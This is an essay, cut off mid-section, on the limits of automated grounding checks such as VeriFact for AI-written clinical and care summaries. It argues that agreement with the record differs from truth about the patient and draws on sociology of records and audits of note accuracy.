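# Grounding checks on care and case records: what "supported by the record" can and cannot guarantee

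## What a grounding check tests

A grounding check is an automated test of whether source documents support each statement in an AI-written text. In health and social care, the source is the record, which consists of the notes, forms, assessments and codes that an organisation keeps about a patient, resident or client. The text is usually a summary, letter or answer that a language model has drafted from that record. Developers build these checks to catch hallucination, the tendency of language models to add fluent details that are not in the source. A claim that passes is labelled "supported", meaning that the source states or implies it.

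A finding that a statement is "supported by the record" does not show that the record is correct. Staff write care records between other tasks and at the end of shifts, for payers, inspectors and courts as well as colleagues.

In an invented example, a carer in a nursing home closes one resident's night log at six in the morning with the entry "fluids offered hourly, resident settled". The carer had a whole corridor to cover, looked in at midnight and again at four, and offered one drink. Later that morning, an AI system drafts a handover summary saying that staff offered fluids every hour overnight and the resident was settled. The grounding check splits this into two claims, finds the log entry, marks both claims as supported and reports a score of 100%. Every part of the software worked, but a nurse who wonders at noon why the resident is confused now has a checked summary that makes dehydration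 seem less likely.

### How the check works

*VeriFact* (Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2025) describes a system of this kind in unusual detail, including the wording of its prompts. The Stanford group posted a preprint in January 2025 and published the final version in the journal NEJM AI that December. VeriFact checks text about a hospital patient against that patient's electronic health record (EHR) in four steps.

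1. **Split the text into claims.** VeriFact can work on whole sentences or on "atomic claims", simple statements that each make a single assertion. A typical AI-written summary in the study came to 8 sentences or 28 atomic claims.
2. **Retrieve passages.** The system has already cut every note in the record into pieces of the same kind and stored them in a searchable database. For each claim it fetches the closest entries, up to 50 of them. The best-performing versions match on meaning and on shared words, then use another model to re-rank the results.
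3. **Judge each claim.** A language model (Llama 3.1 70B in the preprint) compares the claim with the retrieved entries and returns a verdict with a short reason.
4. **Report the share supported.** The output is a score sheet with a percentage for each verdict. Anything the summary should have contained but lacks does not enter the count.

Each claim receives one of three verdicts. *Supported* means the record fully backs the claim. *Not Supported* means the record contradicts the claim or backs only part of it. *Not Addressed* means the record does not mention the matter, so the claim is either invented or something new that a clinician wants to add.

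Chung and colleagues give an example in which VeriFact checked an AI-written summary about a 77-year-old man with an infected bile duct. VeriFact split the summary into 30 claims and found 27 of them supported. One of the other three was that doctors had intubated the man because of worsening septic shock. According to the nursing notes, the team had intubated him for a procedure and removed the tube shortly after he returned to intensive care. The summary's version reads well, and a doctor skimming it would have little reason to go back to the notes.

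### How closely it matches clinicians' verdicts

To test the system, Chung and colleagues took 100 patients from MIMIC-III, a public collection of de-identified records from a Boston hospital. Each patient had two summaries of the same hospital stay, one written by a clinician at the time and one written by a language model from the notes. Splitting these summaries produced 13,290 statements. (*MIMIC-III-Ext-VeriFact-BHC* (Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2026) reports 13,070 in the final release of the data.) Three clinicians judged every statement against the notes, and a majority vote usually settled the answer.

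Clinicians agreed with one another at best 88.5% of the time. VeriFact agreed with the clinicians' settled verdict at best 92.7% of the time, or 93.2% in the version that NEJM AI published, according to HLTH's *Stanford’s VeriFact Uses AI To Verify LLM-Generated Clinical Records* (2026). According to the preprint, VeriFact probably exceeds the average clinician at this task.

That conclusion needs some care, because the preprint's highest figures for VeriFact and the clinicians are for different units of text. On atomic claims, VeriFact reached 88.8% agreement and the clinicians 88.5%. On whole sentences, VeriFact reached 92.7% and the clinicians 84.7%. The preprint also compared VeriFact with a majority vote, which reduces the effect of individual errors, but compared each clinician with another individual clinician.

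A rough correction assumes that there are only two verdicts and that each clinician independently gives the right one with probability *p*. Two clinicians then agree with probability *p*² + (1 − *p*)², so 88.5% agreement corresponds to a *p* of about 94%. The same calculation gives about 92% for sentences. On that estimate, VeriFact is as accurate as an average clinician on sentences and somewhat less accurate on atomic claims. This is still a good result for a program that can run on every summary a hospital produces.

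Clinicians agreed least on unsupported statements, the errors the check is meant to find. When at least one clinician marked a statement Not Supported, pairs of clinicians agreed only 31% to 34% of the time. With three clinicians, a two-to-one split gives one agreeing pair out of three, so a figure near a third means that all three rarely agreed that a claim lacked support.

The number of retrieved entries mattered most of all the settings Chung and colleagues varied. VeriFact matched the clinicians on 72.8% of sentences with 5 entries per claim and 92.7% with 50, and performance was still rising when the team hit the limits of its hardware. Retrieving more entries helps because the support for a claim may be in a nursing note that the search ranks fifteenth, and a judge given only the top five will mark the claim as unsupported. Searching the patient's whole record also worked better than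 searching the current admission alone. Anyone buying a check should ask for both settings, since a low score may reflect a limited search rather than a bad summary.

A deeper search cannot resolve contradictions within the record, though. In another of the study's examples, the claim was that a patient had become confused after taking Ambien, a sleeping pill, instead of methadone. Physicians' notes attributed the confusion to infection, but a nurse's note recorded that the patient had taken the wrong drug the previous afternoon. VeriFact returned Not Supported, citing the infection, when the seven retrieved entries were sorted by relevance, but returned Supported, citing the nurse's note, when the same entries were sorted by time with dates attached. Neither verdict establishes why the patient was confused. Ordering made little difference to agreement across the whole dataset, so such reversals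 may be uncommon.

### Faithful to the record, false of the person

Chung and colleagues call the statements they extract from the text under test "propositions". They call the statements they extract from the record "facts" because, they write, these "represent known truths about the patient". They likewise instruct the judge model to consider the retrieved entries correct and "the source of truth".

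The VeriFact paper lists as a limitation that the system "treats any data about the patient documented in the EHR as the truth". It adds that records contain misdiagnoses and outdated pasted text, and that correcting an error does not remove it. The old note stays in the database, where the search can still find it and the judge will still treat it as true.

*Faithfulness*, the agreement between an output and its source, is distinct from *record accuracy*, the share of recorded statements that match what happened. The nursing-home log contains an example of each combination of the two.

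| | The entry matches the night | The entry does not match the night |
|---|---|---|
| **The summary agrees with the entry** | Staff offered fluids every hour and logged it. The summary repeats the entry. It passes, and it is true. | Staff offered one drink and logged "hourly". The summary repeats the entry. It passes, and it is false. |
| **The summary departs from the entry** | Staff offered fluids every hour and logged it, but the resident took only sips. The summary adds that the resident drank well. It fails, and it is false. | Staff offered one drink and logged "hourly". The summary, drawing on what the resident's daughter saw, mentions one drink. It fails, and it is true. |

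A grounding check can show whether the record supports a statement. It can't show whether the statement is true, because it compares the statement only with the record and not with what actually happened.

VeriFact's test data contain something close to the bottom-right cell. The clinicians who wrote the original hospital summaries had talked to patients and colleagues, and they had read ward and clinic notes that MIMIC-III leaves out. The language model had only the notes in the dataset. As a result, a greater share of the clinicians' statements than of the model's came out as unsupported. VeriFact's agreement with the reviewers also fell, to roughly 65% on atomic claims and 67% on sentences. Some of this is due to the missing notes, and the study does not separate that part from the effect of what the clinicians knew from treating the patients.

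The problem gets worse when a developer uses the check to decide what to rewrite. *Improving Reliability and Explainability of Medical Question Answering Through Atomic Fact-Checking* describes a system that splits medical answers into claims, retrieves evidence and judges each claim much as VeriFact does. A model then rewrites each failed claim and tests it again, for up to three rounds. This removes mistakes when the source is sound, but if the source were the night log, it would change the daughter's "one drink" to "hourly".

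### Why a better judge would not close the gap

A more capable judge model would not help the nursing-home resident. The final VeriFact release includes verdicts from nine judge models, and newer ones are much more capable, but even a perfect judge would pass the false summary. The task is only to check whether the summary agrees with the log, and it does.

*The Gray Zone of Faithfulness* (Ding, Luo and colleagues, 2025) formally defines labels for sentences in AI summaries. A sentence is supported if the source document logically implies it, and contradicting if the document implies that it is false. It is fabricated if it does not contradict the document and does not follow from the document and outside knowledge combined. A sentence is "Out-Dependent" if it follows only once the reader adds outside knowledge, for instance that a golfer who receives a green jacket has won the Masters.

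These definitions assume that *D* and *E* do not contradict each other. Suppose *D* states that staff offered fluids every hour, and *E* includes the fact that they did not. In classical logic, an inconsistent set of statements implies every sentence. Any invention would then follow from *D* and *E*, so nothing could count as fabricated, and every sentence that *D* alone does not imply would meet the definition of Out-Dependent. The scheme therefore works only if we assume that the source is not wrong about the world.

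Ding and colleagues also removed self-contradictory documents from their data. This is sensible for a general test of summarisation, but it would exclude the record of the confused patient above and presumably many other care records.

In *On-Device Deep Research at 4B*, Chaganti (2026) had a small language model write cited briefs on 63 research questions. In one condition, the model received the right sources, meaning the papers cited in a real article on the question. In the other, it used whatever a search returned, and about a third of the papers it cited were not among those cited in the real article.

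The faithfulness scores were no higher when the model had the right papers than when it used papers found by search. With 1,500 characters of each source in view, the sources supported 58.0% of the cited claims with the right papers and 58.1% with the search results. With only 400 characters in view, the figures were 36.7% and 44.6%. Chaganti's explanation is that a model writing from papers it has found tends to make claims those papers can support, whereas the right papers led it to make harder claims that it could not support from so short an extract. Coverage did change, with the briefs citing about 60% of the right papers in one condition and 40% in the other.

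This evidence is limited. Chaganti tested one model of 4 billion parameters, and a second scoring model found a gap of 0.04 in favour of the right papers at 1,500 characters, so the convergence is approximate. The "wrong" sources were papers missing from a list, not false ones. Still, the experiment shows that a faithfulness score can stay nearly flat while the quality of the sources changes a great deal. Chaganti recommends reporting faithfulness alongside a measure of whether the sources were the right ones, which was possible in the experiment because every question came with a reference list. A night log has no such list, so someone would have to check how accurately it records what happened that night.

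### The case for checking against the record

Developers still have a strong case for building the check, starting with how often models invent things. Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2025), in *Medical Hallucination in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare*, surveyed 70 clinicians, of whom 91.8% had come across medical hallucinations and 84.7% thought they could harm patients. Williams (2026), in *Faithful by Design*, cites a study by Asgari and colleagues in which clinicians annotated 12,999 sentences of AI-written clinical summaries. They found hallucinations in 1.47% of the sentences (about 190) and classed 44% of those (about 84) as major, meaning that they could affect diagnosis or treatment.

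Other counts are higher. Ding and colleagues found hallucination in about 6% of summary sentences, even from leading models of 2025 such as GPT-5. Yesil Science's *Hospital AI Tool Hallucinates Twelve Percent of Time* (2026), which covers a preprint by Bodanki and colleagues, reports that a tool inside a hospital's record system invented details about 12% of the time. These studies count different things in different kinds of text, so their rates can be expected to differ. At any of these rates, a hospital that produces thousands of summaries will regularly give its staff invented details. In one way, an invented detail is worse than a false entry such as "fluids offered hourly", because no staff member wrote it and so colleagues have nobody to ask about it.

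Without an automated check, there is often no check at all. The clinicians in the VeriFact study spent 1,618 hours on their first round of verdicts, or nearly two and a half minutes per verdict. At that pace, verifying a typical AI summary of 28 atomic claims by hand would take more than an hour, which is longer than ward staff can spare. *Artificial Authority*, a review of AI judges in healthcare, describes an evaluation in which a model rated the quality of each summary in 22 seconds. Its ratings agreed strongly with those of physicians, who took around 10 minutes per summary.

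Checks of this sort have already been used in live care. At a Stanford inpatient unit, a tool named MedAgentBrief drafted hospital summaries overnight, refined them, checked them for hallucinations and linked each statement to its source note, epocrates reports. The pilot lasted 10 weeks and involved 11 physicians. The researchers found that the summaries had low potential for harm, according to TechTarget's *Agentic AI discharge summaries linked to safety, clinician wellbeing*. The links may be the most valuable part for a reader who doubts the record, because they lead back to the original entry, with its author and time.

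The developers' best argument is that clinicians also depend on the record. A doctor who takes over a ward at night works from the same notes, and VeriFact's procedure imitates doctors' own chart review. A false night log will mislead a doctor whether they read the log itself or a summary of it. On this view, the check removes one source of error and adds none, and it is unfair to blame it for errors in the record.

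This seems right as a defence of what the check measures, but it goes too far if it means that a doctor and a judge model use the record in the same way. A doctor who opens the log sees a stock phrase, timestamped 6 a.m., that covers eight hours in five words. The doctor can discount it, look at the water jug or ring the carer. VeriFact's judge also receives the type of note behind each entry and, in some versions, the time, so it has some of the information it would need to doubt an entry, but its instructions are to treat every entry as correct.

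## Finding out what a record was written for

A doctor can discount the stock phrase in the night log because doctors know how carers fill in logs and what happens to a carer who leaves one blank. The log doesn't include that information, so anyone who builds or buys a grounding check has to learn it from other sources, starting with what purpose each kind of entry serves for the people who write it.

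### What the clinic folders contained

The American sociologist Harold Garfinkel gave the classic account of this problem in a 1967 chapter, "'Good' organizational reasons for 'bad' clinic records". Its German translation, *„Gute“ organisatorische Gründe für „schlechte“ Krankenakten* (Garfinkel, 2000), describes a study that ran for several years at the psychiatric outpatient clinic of the University of California, Los Angeles. The team wanted to know what criteria the clinic used to choose applicants for treatment. It planned to follow a group of applicants through admission, psychiatric examination and treatment, and to count how many dropped out at each stage. The clinic gave the team access to its case folders, and the team assumed that closely supervised coders could copy out all the information the study needed.

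They could not. Garfinkel raised the required qualification to a sociology degree, allowed the coders to draw inferences and urged them to search hard. The team also added its own form to the folders to record each patient's dealings with staff. Of 47 items about those dealings, the coders could answer 18 for about 90% of cases, but for another 20 they found information in 30% of cases or fewer. A selection from the 661 cases shows how uneven the folders were. Where the two figures in a row do not total 100%, the coders inferred the rest.

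| Item | Coders read it directly from the folder | Coders found nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Clinician at the intake interview | 99.7% | 0.3% |
| Patient's sex | 99.5% | 0.2% |
| Name of the first therapist | 96.2% | 3.8% |
| Psychiatric diagnosis | 82.8% | 17.2% |
| Reason for turning an applicant away | 71.4% | 19.7% |
| How staff told the applicant | 59.0% | 31.5% |
| Occupation | 39.0% | 55.6% |
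| Motivation for therapy | 28.4% | 32.0% |
| Whether the intake conference was planned or improvised | 9.6% | 44.6% |

The folders nearly always named the clinicians who dealt with the patient at first contact, at the intake interview and at the start of therapy. Only about half named the staff member in charge of the intake conference. The folders contained little about how staff had reached a decision, which was the subject of the study.

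Garfinkel considers several explanations. One is the effort of collecting information, since staff can record a patient's age and sex at a glance but need an interview to get a work history. Staff also have little motive to collect information for some unknown future purpose, and being candid can damage a career. Forms can also distort a case, because a conscientious clinician may follow the rules and tick "yes" or "no" while knowing that neither fits. A small change in clinic procedure can also alter what a term on the form means, even when the printed wording stays the same.

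Garfinkel concedes that a stronger manager could perhaps fix all of this. But he mainly argues that even with better management, the folders would still look poor to a researcher, because staff keep them for purposes other than research.

### An account, or proof of a duty met

Garfinkel contrasts two ways of reading a folder. His model for the first, which he calls "actuarial", is a record of instalment payments. The record's terms are standard, so a clerk who has never met the borrower can read it as well as anyone. If the balance does not match the payments, something is missing, and the clerk can prove it from the record alone.

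Garfinkel calls the other reading "contractual". He means the general understanding of what a clinic owes to patients who have put themselves in its hands, not a signed agreement. Staff assemble the folder in case someone later has to show that the clinic and the patient dealt with each other as they should have. If a court, a state agency or a colleague asks for a justification, a clinician can put one together from the folder's contents. Staff don't know in advance which pieces will be needed, so they keep many fragments, most of them unexplained.

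He argues that a clinic puts proof of proper care first when it decides what to write down and how to keep it, and that other uses of the records therefore get erratic results. He does not claim that folders contain only what ought to have happened, or that clinicians usually read them contractually.

The table cannot prove this, because many of the same figures could also be explained by the effort of recording. A clinician's name, for example, is quick to write and also fixes responsibility. A few rows do favour Garfinkel's explanation. Noting that a conference was improvised takes one word, yet coders could read the answer directly in fewer than one folder in ten. A clinic has little reason to keep evidence of improvisation, but this is an inference from one university clinic with paper files, and the chapter offers no test to separate the two explanations.

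What Garfinkel has to say about readers matters most for a grounding check. To read a folder without finding it incongruous, a clinician must know and use five things:

- the particular people to whom the record refers
- the people who contributed to it
- how the clinic actually operates at the time of reading
- the history that the reader shares with those patients and colleagues
- the clinic's procedures, including its ways of reading a record.

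A judge model like VeriFact's has almost none of this knowledge. It is told to treat every entry as true, so it gives all of them what Garfinkel would call an actuarial reading, including those that staff wrote to prove they had met a duty. On that reading, "fluids offered hourly" means that the carer offered a drink about eight times. A nurse who has worked nights in that home will usually read the entry contractually, to mean that the carer on duty accepts responsibility for the fluid round and is ready to say that it met the standard.

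Egon Bittner, who collaborated on the chapter, examined how the clinic's priorities left some people who telephoned for help out of its records. The clinic kept no trace of a call if the switchboard could not connect the caller to the social worker on duty and the social worker could not reach the caller later. In *The Settings and Procedure of the Study*, a reprinted chapter of a 1961 dissertation, Bittner (2013) put this loss at about 20%. Social workers then left out calls that they judged irrelevant to a psychiatric clinic, which removed at least another 20%. A researcher working from the records could expect to find no more than about 60% of the people who had applied.

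Bittner asked the social workers to keep a separate list of the calls they did not file. They handed over about fifty entries. Only 14 identified the caller, and seven of those callers were already in the register. Bittner rang three of the remaining seven, and all three numbers were wrong. The social workers were busy, and the list served Bittner's purpose rather than their own.

The entries that social workers made for their own use held up much better. Bittner and a group of nurses later interviewed 141 applicants who had got no further than a first contact. In all but one case, what they heard was compatible with the social worker's report. "Compatible" is a loose standard, and Bittner applied it himself. Even so, we can't conclude from Garfinkel that clinic records are generally false, because the same office produced both usable reports and a useless list within a few months.

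### Why short notes suit the people who write them

Research on British general practice was less critical of thin records. Heath (1982), in *Preserving the consultation*, examined the cards on which family doctors kept their notes and found that doctors rely on shared practices for writing and understanding them. In an invented example, a card carries only a date, the words "chesty again" and the name of an antibiotic. A colleague can infer that the patient has an infection, has had several, and was examined without any alarming findings, since the doctor would have noted those. Such short entries save the writer time and let a colleague review a year of visits quickly.

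The subtitle of Heath and Luff's *Documents and professional practice* (2000) reverses Garfinkel's title, referring to "bad" organisational reasons for "good" clinical records. In a 1996 version of the work, they described a computer system meant to give general practices more precise data and feed a national database. It fixed the order in which doctors went through the record, separated items that had been side by side on the card, and limited the length of entries. Doctors responded by keeping paper records alongside the computer ones, and neither was satisfactory. Many were still keeping both when Heath, Luff and Sanchez Svensson reviewed the field in *Technology and medical practice* (2003). One reason is that doctors write and consult the notes while the patient is talking, so a record that suits a database can get in the way of a consultation.

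For a grounding check, brevity causes errors in the opposite direction from the night log. If a summary of the invented card states that the doctor found no sign of pneumonia, most colleagues would accept it, but a strict judge will return Not Addressed because no entry mentions pneumonia. A more lenient judge, told to treat anything unrecorded as normal, would pass the statement, but it would also pass it on a day when the doctor was running late and never used the stethoscope. The card is identical in both cases, so telling them apart requires knowledge of that doctor and that day.

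### When the record shapes the patient

People ordinarily assume that records result from events and do not cause them. In *Records as Phenomena*, a thesis on medical records, Raffel identifies this one-way relation as the basic idea behind treating a record as true or false. Berg and Bowker (1996) argue in *The Multiple Bodies of the Medical Record* that records in a hospital also influence events.

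Their example is Mr Wood, a cancer patient on a Dutch ward whose record ran to some 120 pages. His temperature sheet divided each day into eight-hour periods, so nurses took his temperature every eight hours. A peak in the curve would prompt doctors to give an antibiotic, and they would use the same curve to judge whether it worked. The sheet also subtracted the fluids coming out from the fluids going in, which gave a balance for staff to correct. Doctors began most daily notes with a short summary drawn partly from earlier entries, and later doctors read and rewrote those summaries. Berg and Bowker argue that the form helps to produce the patient it describes, because it helps to determine when Wood sleeps, what staff measure and what they treat.

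They go on to say that it becomes "meaningless to debate" whether treatment addresses the body itself or its representation. That is too strong for a grounding check, since a resident who has had one drink in eight hours is short of water regardless of what is in the log. But their account explains how a false entry can come to look well supported. If the morning nurse trusts "fluids offered hourly", nobody starts a fluid chart, and the day's later notes contain nothing about thirst. A check that searches the whole record will then find several entries that fit the log and none that contradict it. Those entries add no support, because they all go back to the same carer. Corroboration has to come from evidence about the same event that was neither derived from the entry nor produced under the same incentive.

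Organisations other than the one keeping a record can also shape what goes into it. *When data drive health* (Koopman, Jones and colleagues, 2021) traces the standard formats of American health data through public health in the 1920s, insurance in the 1930s and 1940s, and clinical practice in the 1950s and 1960s. Insurers standardised their forms before clinics did, so clinical records had to fit around information that insurers already required. Koopman and colleagues compare this to laying fibre-optic cable along old railway lines. A record's format therefore determines what counts as an answer before anyone has seen the patient.

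The order of events does not prove influence, and this history is American, so a British care home will have inherited different forms. But doctors still complain of the effect. Koopman and colleagues repeat an exchange from 2020 in which one doctor asked why hospital notes were useless for understanding a patient's stay, and another answered that staff used them for billing. Ginsberg, a psychologist who draws on Garfinkel, sees distorted charts as short-sighted adaptations to such conditions, and wants payers and accrediting bodies to anticipate how their demands for data will affect the notes.

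### Whether anyone can safely reuse a record

In his 1991 editorial *Use and Abuse of Computer-Stored Medical Records*, the Dutch medical informatician Johan van der Lei responded to problems of this kind with a strict rule that people should use data only for the purpose for which they were collected. He added that if nobody defined a purpose before collecting the data, nobody should use them.

Van der Lei's rule is a good warning, but it is hard to apply to care records because most entries have several purposes. The night log is kept to inform the morning shift and to show that the home did its duty. The rule would permit a handover summary because it serves the first purpose, but it gives no help with the second, even though the second shaped the log's wording.

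The best reply is that anyone can reuse a record if they treat it as evidence of what the organisation did. The night log is then evidence that a carer completed it at six in the morning using a familiar phrase. An order for a blood test at three in the morning is evidence that someone thought the test could not wait. Neither inference depends on the writer having been right about the patient.

Denis Agniel, Isaac Kohane and Griffin Weber tested something close to this reply in *Biases in Electronic Health Record Data due to Processes within the Healthcare System* (BMJ, 2018). They studied 272 kinds of laboratory test in the records of 669,452 patients at two Boston hospitals. For each kind, they compared how well the result predicted whether the patient would be alive three years later with how well the timing alone predicted it: the hour, the day of the week and how often doctors ordered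 the test.

Whether a laboratory test had been ordered, regardless of its result, had a statistically significant association with survival for 233 of the 272 tests (86%). The study compared the time of the order with the result as predictors for 174 tests, and the time was more accurate for 118 of them (68%). Unlike the result, which describes the patient's blood, the time of the order reflects a clinician's decision.

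This strongly supports reading records as traces. It also bears out van der Lei's warning, since an analyst who took the results as a plain description of patients would have missed much of what the data contained. Agniel and colleagues judged such records useful when the analyst accounts for how the hospital works, and otherwise unsuitable for many research questions.

The result does not carry over easily to a night log. A computer stamps the time on a laboratory order, so no one has a reason to distort it, whereas a carer chooses the words of a log. A pattern across hundreds of thousands of patients also cannot verify one sentence about one resident. And the meaning of a trace depends on local routine. If a hospital moved its routine blood tests to three in the morning, a test at that hour would no longer suggest that staff were worried, much as Garfinkel's printed terms changed meaning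 when the clinic changed its procedures. So the reply succeeds, but only for a reader who knows the routine, and only for claims about what staff did or wrote.

### Five questions for each type of entry

Five questions cover most of the work of learning the routine. They apply to types of entry rather than to whole folders, because one folder can hold both a laboratory result that any reader can take literally and a phrase that no experienced reader would take literally.

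1. *Who wrote it?* The name on the entry may not settle this. *Caring for the patient, caring for the record*, a 2015 study of back-office work in general practice, describes a surgery where administrators did much of the summarising and coding of patients' notes, with guidance from doctors. Coding of this kind takes judgement, so the coder is partly an author.
2. *For which reader?* Follow the entry after someone saves it. Find out who opens it and what they do next.
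3. *How long after the event?* Compare the time at which the software saved the entry with the time of the event it describes. Twelve "hourly" entries saved within two minutes are one entry.
4. *What reward or penalty hung on the wording?* Ask staff what happens if the box is blank, and what happens if it contains the unwelcome answer. Payment rules and inspections often come up here.
5. *Who could contradict it?* Look for a person who saw the event and might read the entry, or for an object that somebody could count or weigh.

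Managers can give the official answers, but learning how the forms are used in practice requires asking the people who fill them in, ideally during a shift. The answers need revisiting whenever the form or the procedure changes. For three entries about the resident in the invented nursing home, they might look like this.

| | Medication chart: initials beside the 8 a.m. dose | Falls risk assessment: "medium risk, no change" | Daily note: "settled day, ate well" |
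|---|---|---|---|
| Who wrote it? | The carer on the medicine round | A nurse, starting from last month's form | A carer, perhaps writing for six residents in a row |
| For which reader? | Whoever gives the next dose | Colleagues planning care, the manager, inspectors | The next shift, sometimes the family |
| How long after? | Seconds, or the end of the round | Up to a month | Up to a whole shift |
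| What hung on it? | A gap brings questions, initials do not | A high score calls for staff or equipment, a low one looks bad after a fall | A missing note brings a reprimand, a recorded worry brings more work |
| Who could contradict it? | Anyone who counts the tablets | The accident book, a physiotherapist, relatives | The resident, visitors, the weight chart |

Of these, the medication chart comes closest to Garfinkel's instalment account, because the remaining tablets can be checked against it like a balance. If the pharmacy delivered 28 tablets and the chart shows 20 doses of one tablet each, eight should remain. If ten remain, at least two initialled doses never left the box. Without a count, the chart supports the statement that a carer signed for the 8 a.m. dose. A full count that matches makes it likely that the tablets left the box as charted, but it cannot show that the resident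 swallowed them, so neither the chart nor the count supports a summary that reads "took all medication".

The risk assessment is a judgement about the future, so there is no event for it to match. The summary "A nurse assessed the risk as medium on 3 March" keeps the author, the date and the fact that somebody was estimating, all of which "the resident is at medium risk of falling" leaves out. Staff have incentives to rate the risk too high and incentives to rate it too low, and only someone who knows the home can say which are stronger. The words "no change" are especially suspect because they take the least effort to write. If the accident book shows two falls since the previous assessment, a check that retrieves only assessment forms will miss them and mark "no change" as supported.

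The daily note is the hardest of the three, since a carer may put anything in it. "Settled day, ate well" would fit almost any resident on almost any day, and a resident with dementia may be unable to dispute it. The weight chart can test "ate well", but only over weeks. Suppose the same note continues, "Refused her pudding and asked for her sister twice. I forgot the two o'clock drink." Those details are specific to one person and one afternoon, and the last exposes the carer to blame, so nobody gains by inventing it. A grounding check returns the same result for the stock phrase and the admission, although a nurse looking for the cause of the resident's confusion should put far more weight on the forgotten drink.

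## Measuring how far notes match events

An experienced nurse would give the forgotten drink more weight than "settled day, ate well", but could not say how much more. Measuring a record's accuracy requires a second account of the same events, independent of the note, and an entry-by-entry comparison of the two. Researchers have seldom done this for doctors' notes, partly because it is expensive and partly because clinicians tend to resist audits. *Using standardised patients to measure physicians' practice*, a validation study in the BMJ, adds that sitting in on real consultations is difficult because it requires consent and because doctors tend to perform better under observation.

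The second account can come from several places, each with its own gaps.

| Second account | Well suited to | Likely gaps |
|---|---|---|
| An observer in the room | Physical acts, such as listening to the chest | Acts that a lay observer does not recognise, or that happen after the observer leaves |
| An actor posing as a patient, with a hidden recorder | Ordinary behaviour, compared with a known script | Silent physical acts, serious illness, patients the doctor has known for years |
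| An open recording | Everything people say, with a transcript to recheck | Events off camera, and habits that people drop while being filmed |
| The patient reading the note | Medical history, and events that never took place | Anything the patient forgot, did not notice or could not judge |
| A photograph, scale or sensor | One physical quantity | Everything else |

The direction of the comparison also affects the result. Checking each entry in the note against the event finds false entries, while checking each part of the event against the note finds omissions. The first comparison is the relevant one for a grounding check, because the check passes statements that somebody wrote down, but several of the best-known figures come from the second.

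### Observers in the emergency department

In *Concordance Between Electronic Clinical Documentation and Physicians' Observed Behavior*, Berdahl, Moran and colleagues (2019) checked whether the questions and examinations recorded in doctors' notes had taken place. They followed nine licensed emergency doctors, all still in specialist training, through 180 consultations at two US teaching hospitals, focusing on two sections of each note. The "review of systems" lists the symptoms the doctor asked about, grouped by body system (heart, lungs, skin and so on), and the physical examination lists what the doctor examined. Both sections had grown long under US payment rules, and software often fills them with ready-made text.

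Audio recorders captured the questions about symptoms. For the examination, an observer in the room ticked off each manoeuvre on a checklist. Ten of the 12 observers were undergraduates, who trained for two sessions and scored above 97% on a video test. Two observers independently watched the same examination for 53 patients, and their checklists agreed 96.8% of the time. The people who extracted data from the notes did not see the observations, and the people who coded the observations did not see the notes.

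The doctors thought they had joined a time-and-motion study. The hospitals' ethics boards had approved this deception, and the researchers revealed it after collecting the data. Three of the 12 doctors then withdrew, citing privacy, which cut the sample from 240 consultations to 180. If those three had more reason than the others to worry about their notes, the published figures overstate how closely the notes matched events.

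Berdahl and colleagues scored ambiguous cases in the doctors' favor. When a symptom could belong to more than one body system, they assigned it in the way that raised the number of systems discussed and lowered the number documented. They also counted an examination entry only if it implied a visible act. They counted "lungs clear to auscultation" because it implies a stethoscope, but not "respirations unlabored", because a doctor can see that from the doorway. Of 1,701 documented examination systems, 272 contained nothing an observer could have verified.

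The recordings confirmed 755 of the 1,961 body systems in the symptom reviews, or 38.5%. The typical note covered 14 systems, and the typical conversation five. Much of the gap came from 97 consultations in which the doctor had written that all other systems were negative, which the researchers counted as a claim to have covered all 14. When they ignored that statement, they confirmed 54.2% of the entries. For physical examinations, observers confirmed 760 of 1,429 verifiable systems, or 53.2%.

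Berdahl and colleagues then asked whether the false entries involved examinations that mattered. They sorted documented examinations by body region and by the patient's reason for the visit. The table shows how often observers did not see the documented examination.

| Patient's complaint | Ear, nose and throat examination | Heart and lung examination | Abdominal, urinary or genital examination |
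|---|---|---|---|
| Ear, nose or throat | 0 of 8 | 2 of 7 | 3 of 5 |
| Chest pain or shortness of breath | 22 of 26 | 4 of 38 | 13 of 39 |
| Abdominal, urinary or genital | 27 of 33 | 8 of 45 | 3 of 55 |

Of the 101 examination entries that matched the patient's complaint, 7 (7%) were unsubstantiated, compared with 75 of the 155 (48%) that did not match. The doctors nearly always examined the part of the body the patient came in about, and most of the unsubstantiated entries concerned parts with little relevance to the visit.

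This is reassuring about the care those patients received that day, but less so about later uses of the record, because the two kinds of entry look alike. Suppose a patient who came in with stomach pain returns a year later with hearing loss. An AI summary that reports normal ears at the previous visit will pass a grounding check, and a doctor may conclude that the problem is new.

The study's nine doctors all came from one training programme, so they cannot represent emergency medicine, and senior doctors may write notes differently. Student observers may have missed manoeuvres that only a doctor would notice, or contact that took place without them. A senior doctor also signed each note and may have examined the patient with no observer present. Such omissions would make the true accuracy higher than 53.2%. On the other hand, doctors who know they are being watched may examine patients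 more thoroughly than usual. No earlier work had validated the analysis by complaint, and some of its cells are very small. Berdahl and colleagues conclude only that their results "raise the possibility" that some notes misrepresent what doctors did.

Each doctor's notes were similarly accurate at the two hospitals, although scribes helped with the notes for almost every consultation at one hospital and none at the other. With so few doctors, this is weak evidence, but it suggests that doctors keep their documentation habits when they move between hospitals.

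### Actors with hidden recorders

An observer in the room is hard to hide, so researchers can instead use an "unannounced standardised patient", an actor who books an appointment, plays a scripted case and secretly records the visit. Because of the script, researchers know in advance what the doctor ought to ask, and every doctor sees the same case.

*How accurate is the medical record?* (Weiner, Wang and colleagues, in the informatics journal JAMIA, 2020) used this method to check 105 notes by 36 physicians. Eight actors played the patients in four cases. The notes included 181 findings that the recordings showed to be false and omitted 455 that they should have included. Ninety percent of the notes had at least one error.

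That comes to about 1.7 false findings and 4.3 omissions per note. These counts alone don't give a note's accuracy, which also depends on how much of the note is correct. With 1.7 false findings, a note containing 10 findings is 83% accurate, and one containing 40 is 96% accurate. A figure such as "90% of notes contain an error" is even harder to interpret, because a longer note has more chances to contain one.

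*Impact of Unannounced Standardized Patient Audit and Feedback* (Schwartz, Peskin and colleagues, 2020) came closer to the figure needed for a grounding check. The researchers sent actors on 217 visits to 59 primary care clinicians in New Jersey. The actors' scripts were built around diabetes and back pain, and also gave clinicians openings to deal with smoking, depression and cancer screening. The researchers listened to the recording of each visit for the tasks a good clinician would perform, then looked for the same tasks in the note, so each task had four possible results.

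| | In the note | Not in the note |
|---|---|---|
| **On the recording** | Correct | Undocumented |
| **Not on the recording** | Fictitious | Unperformed |

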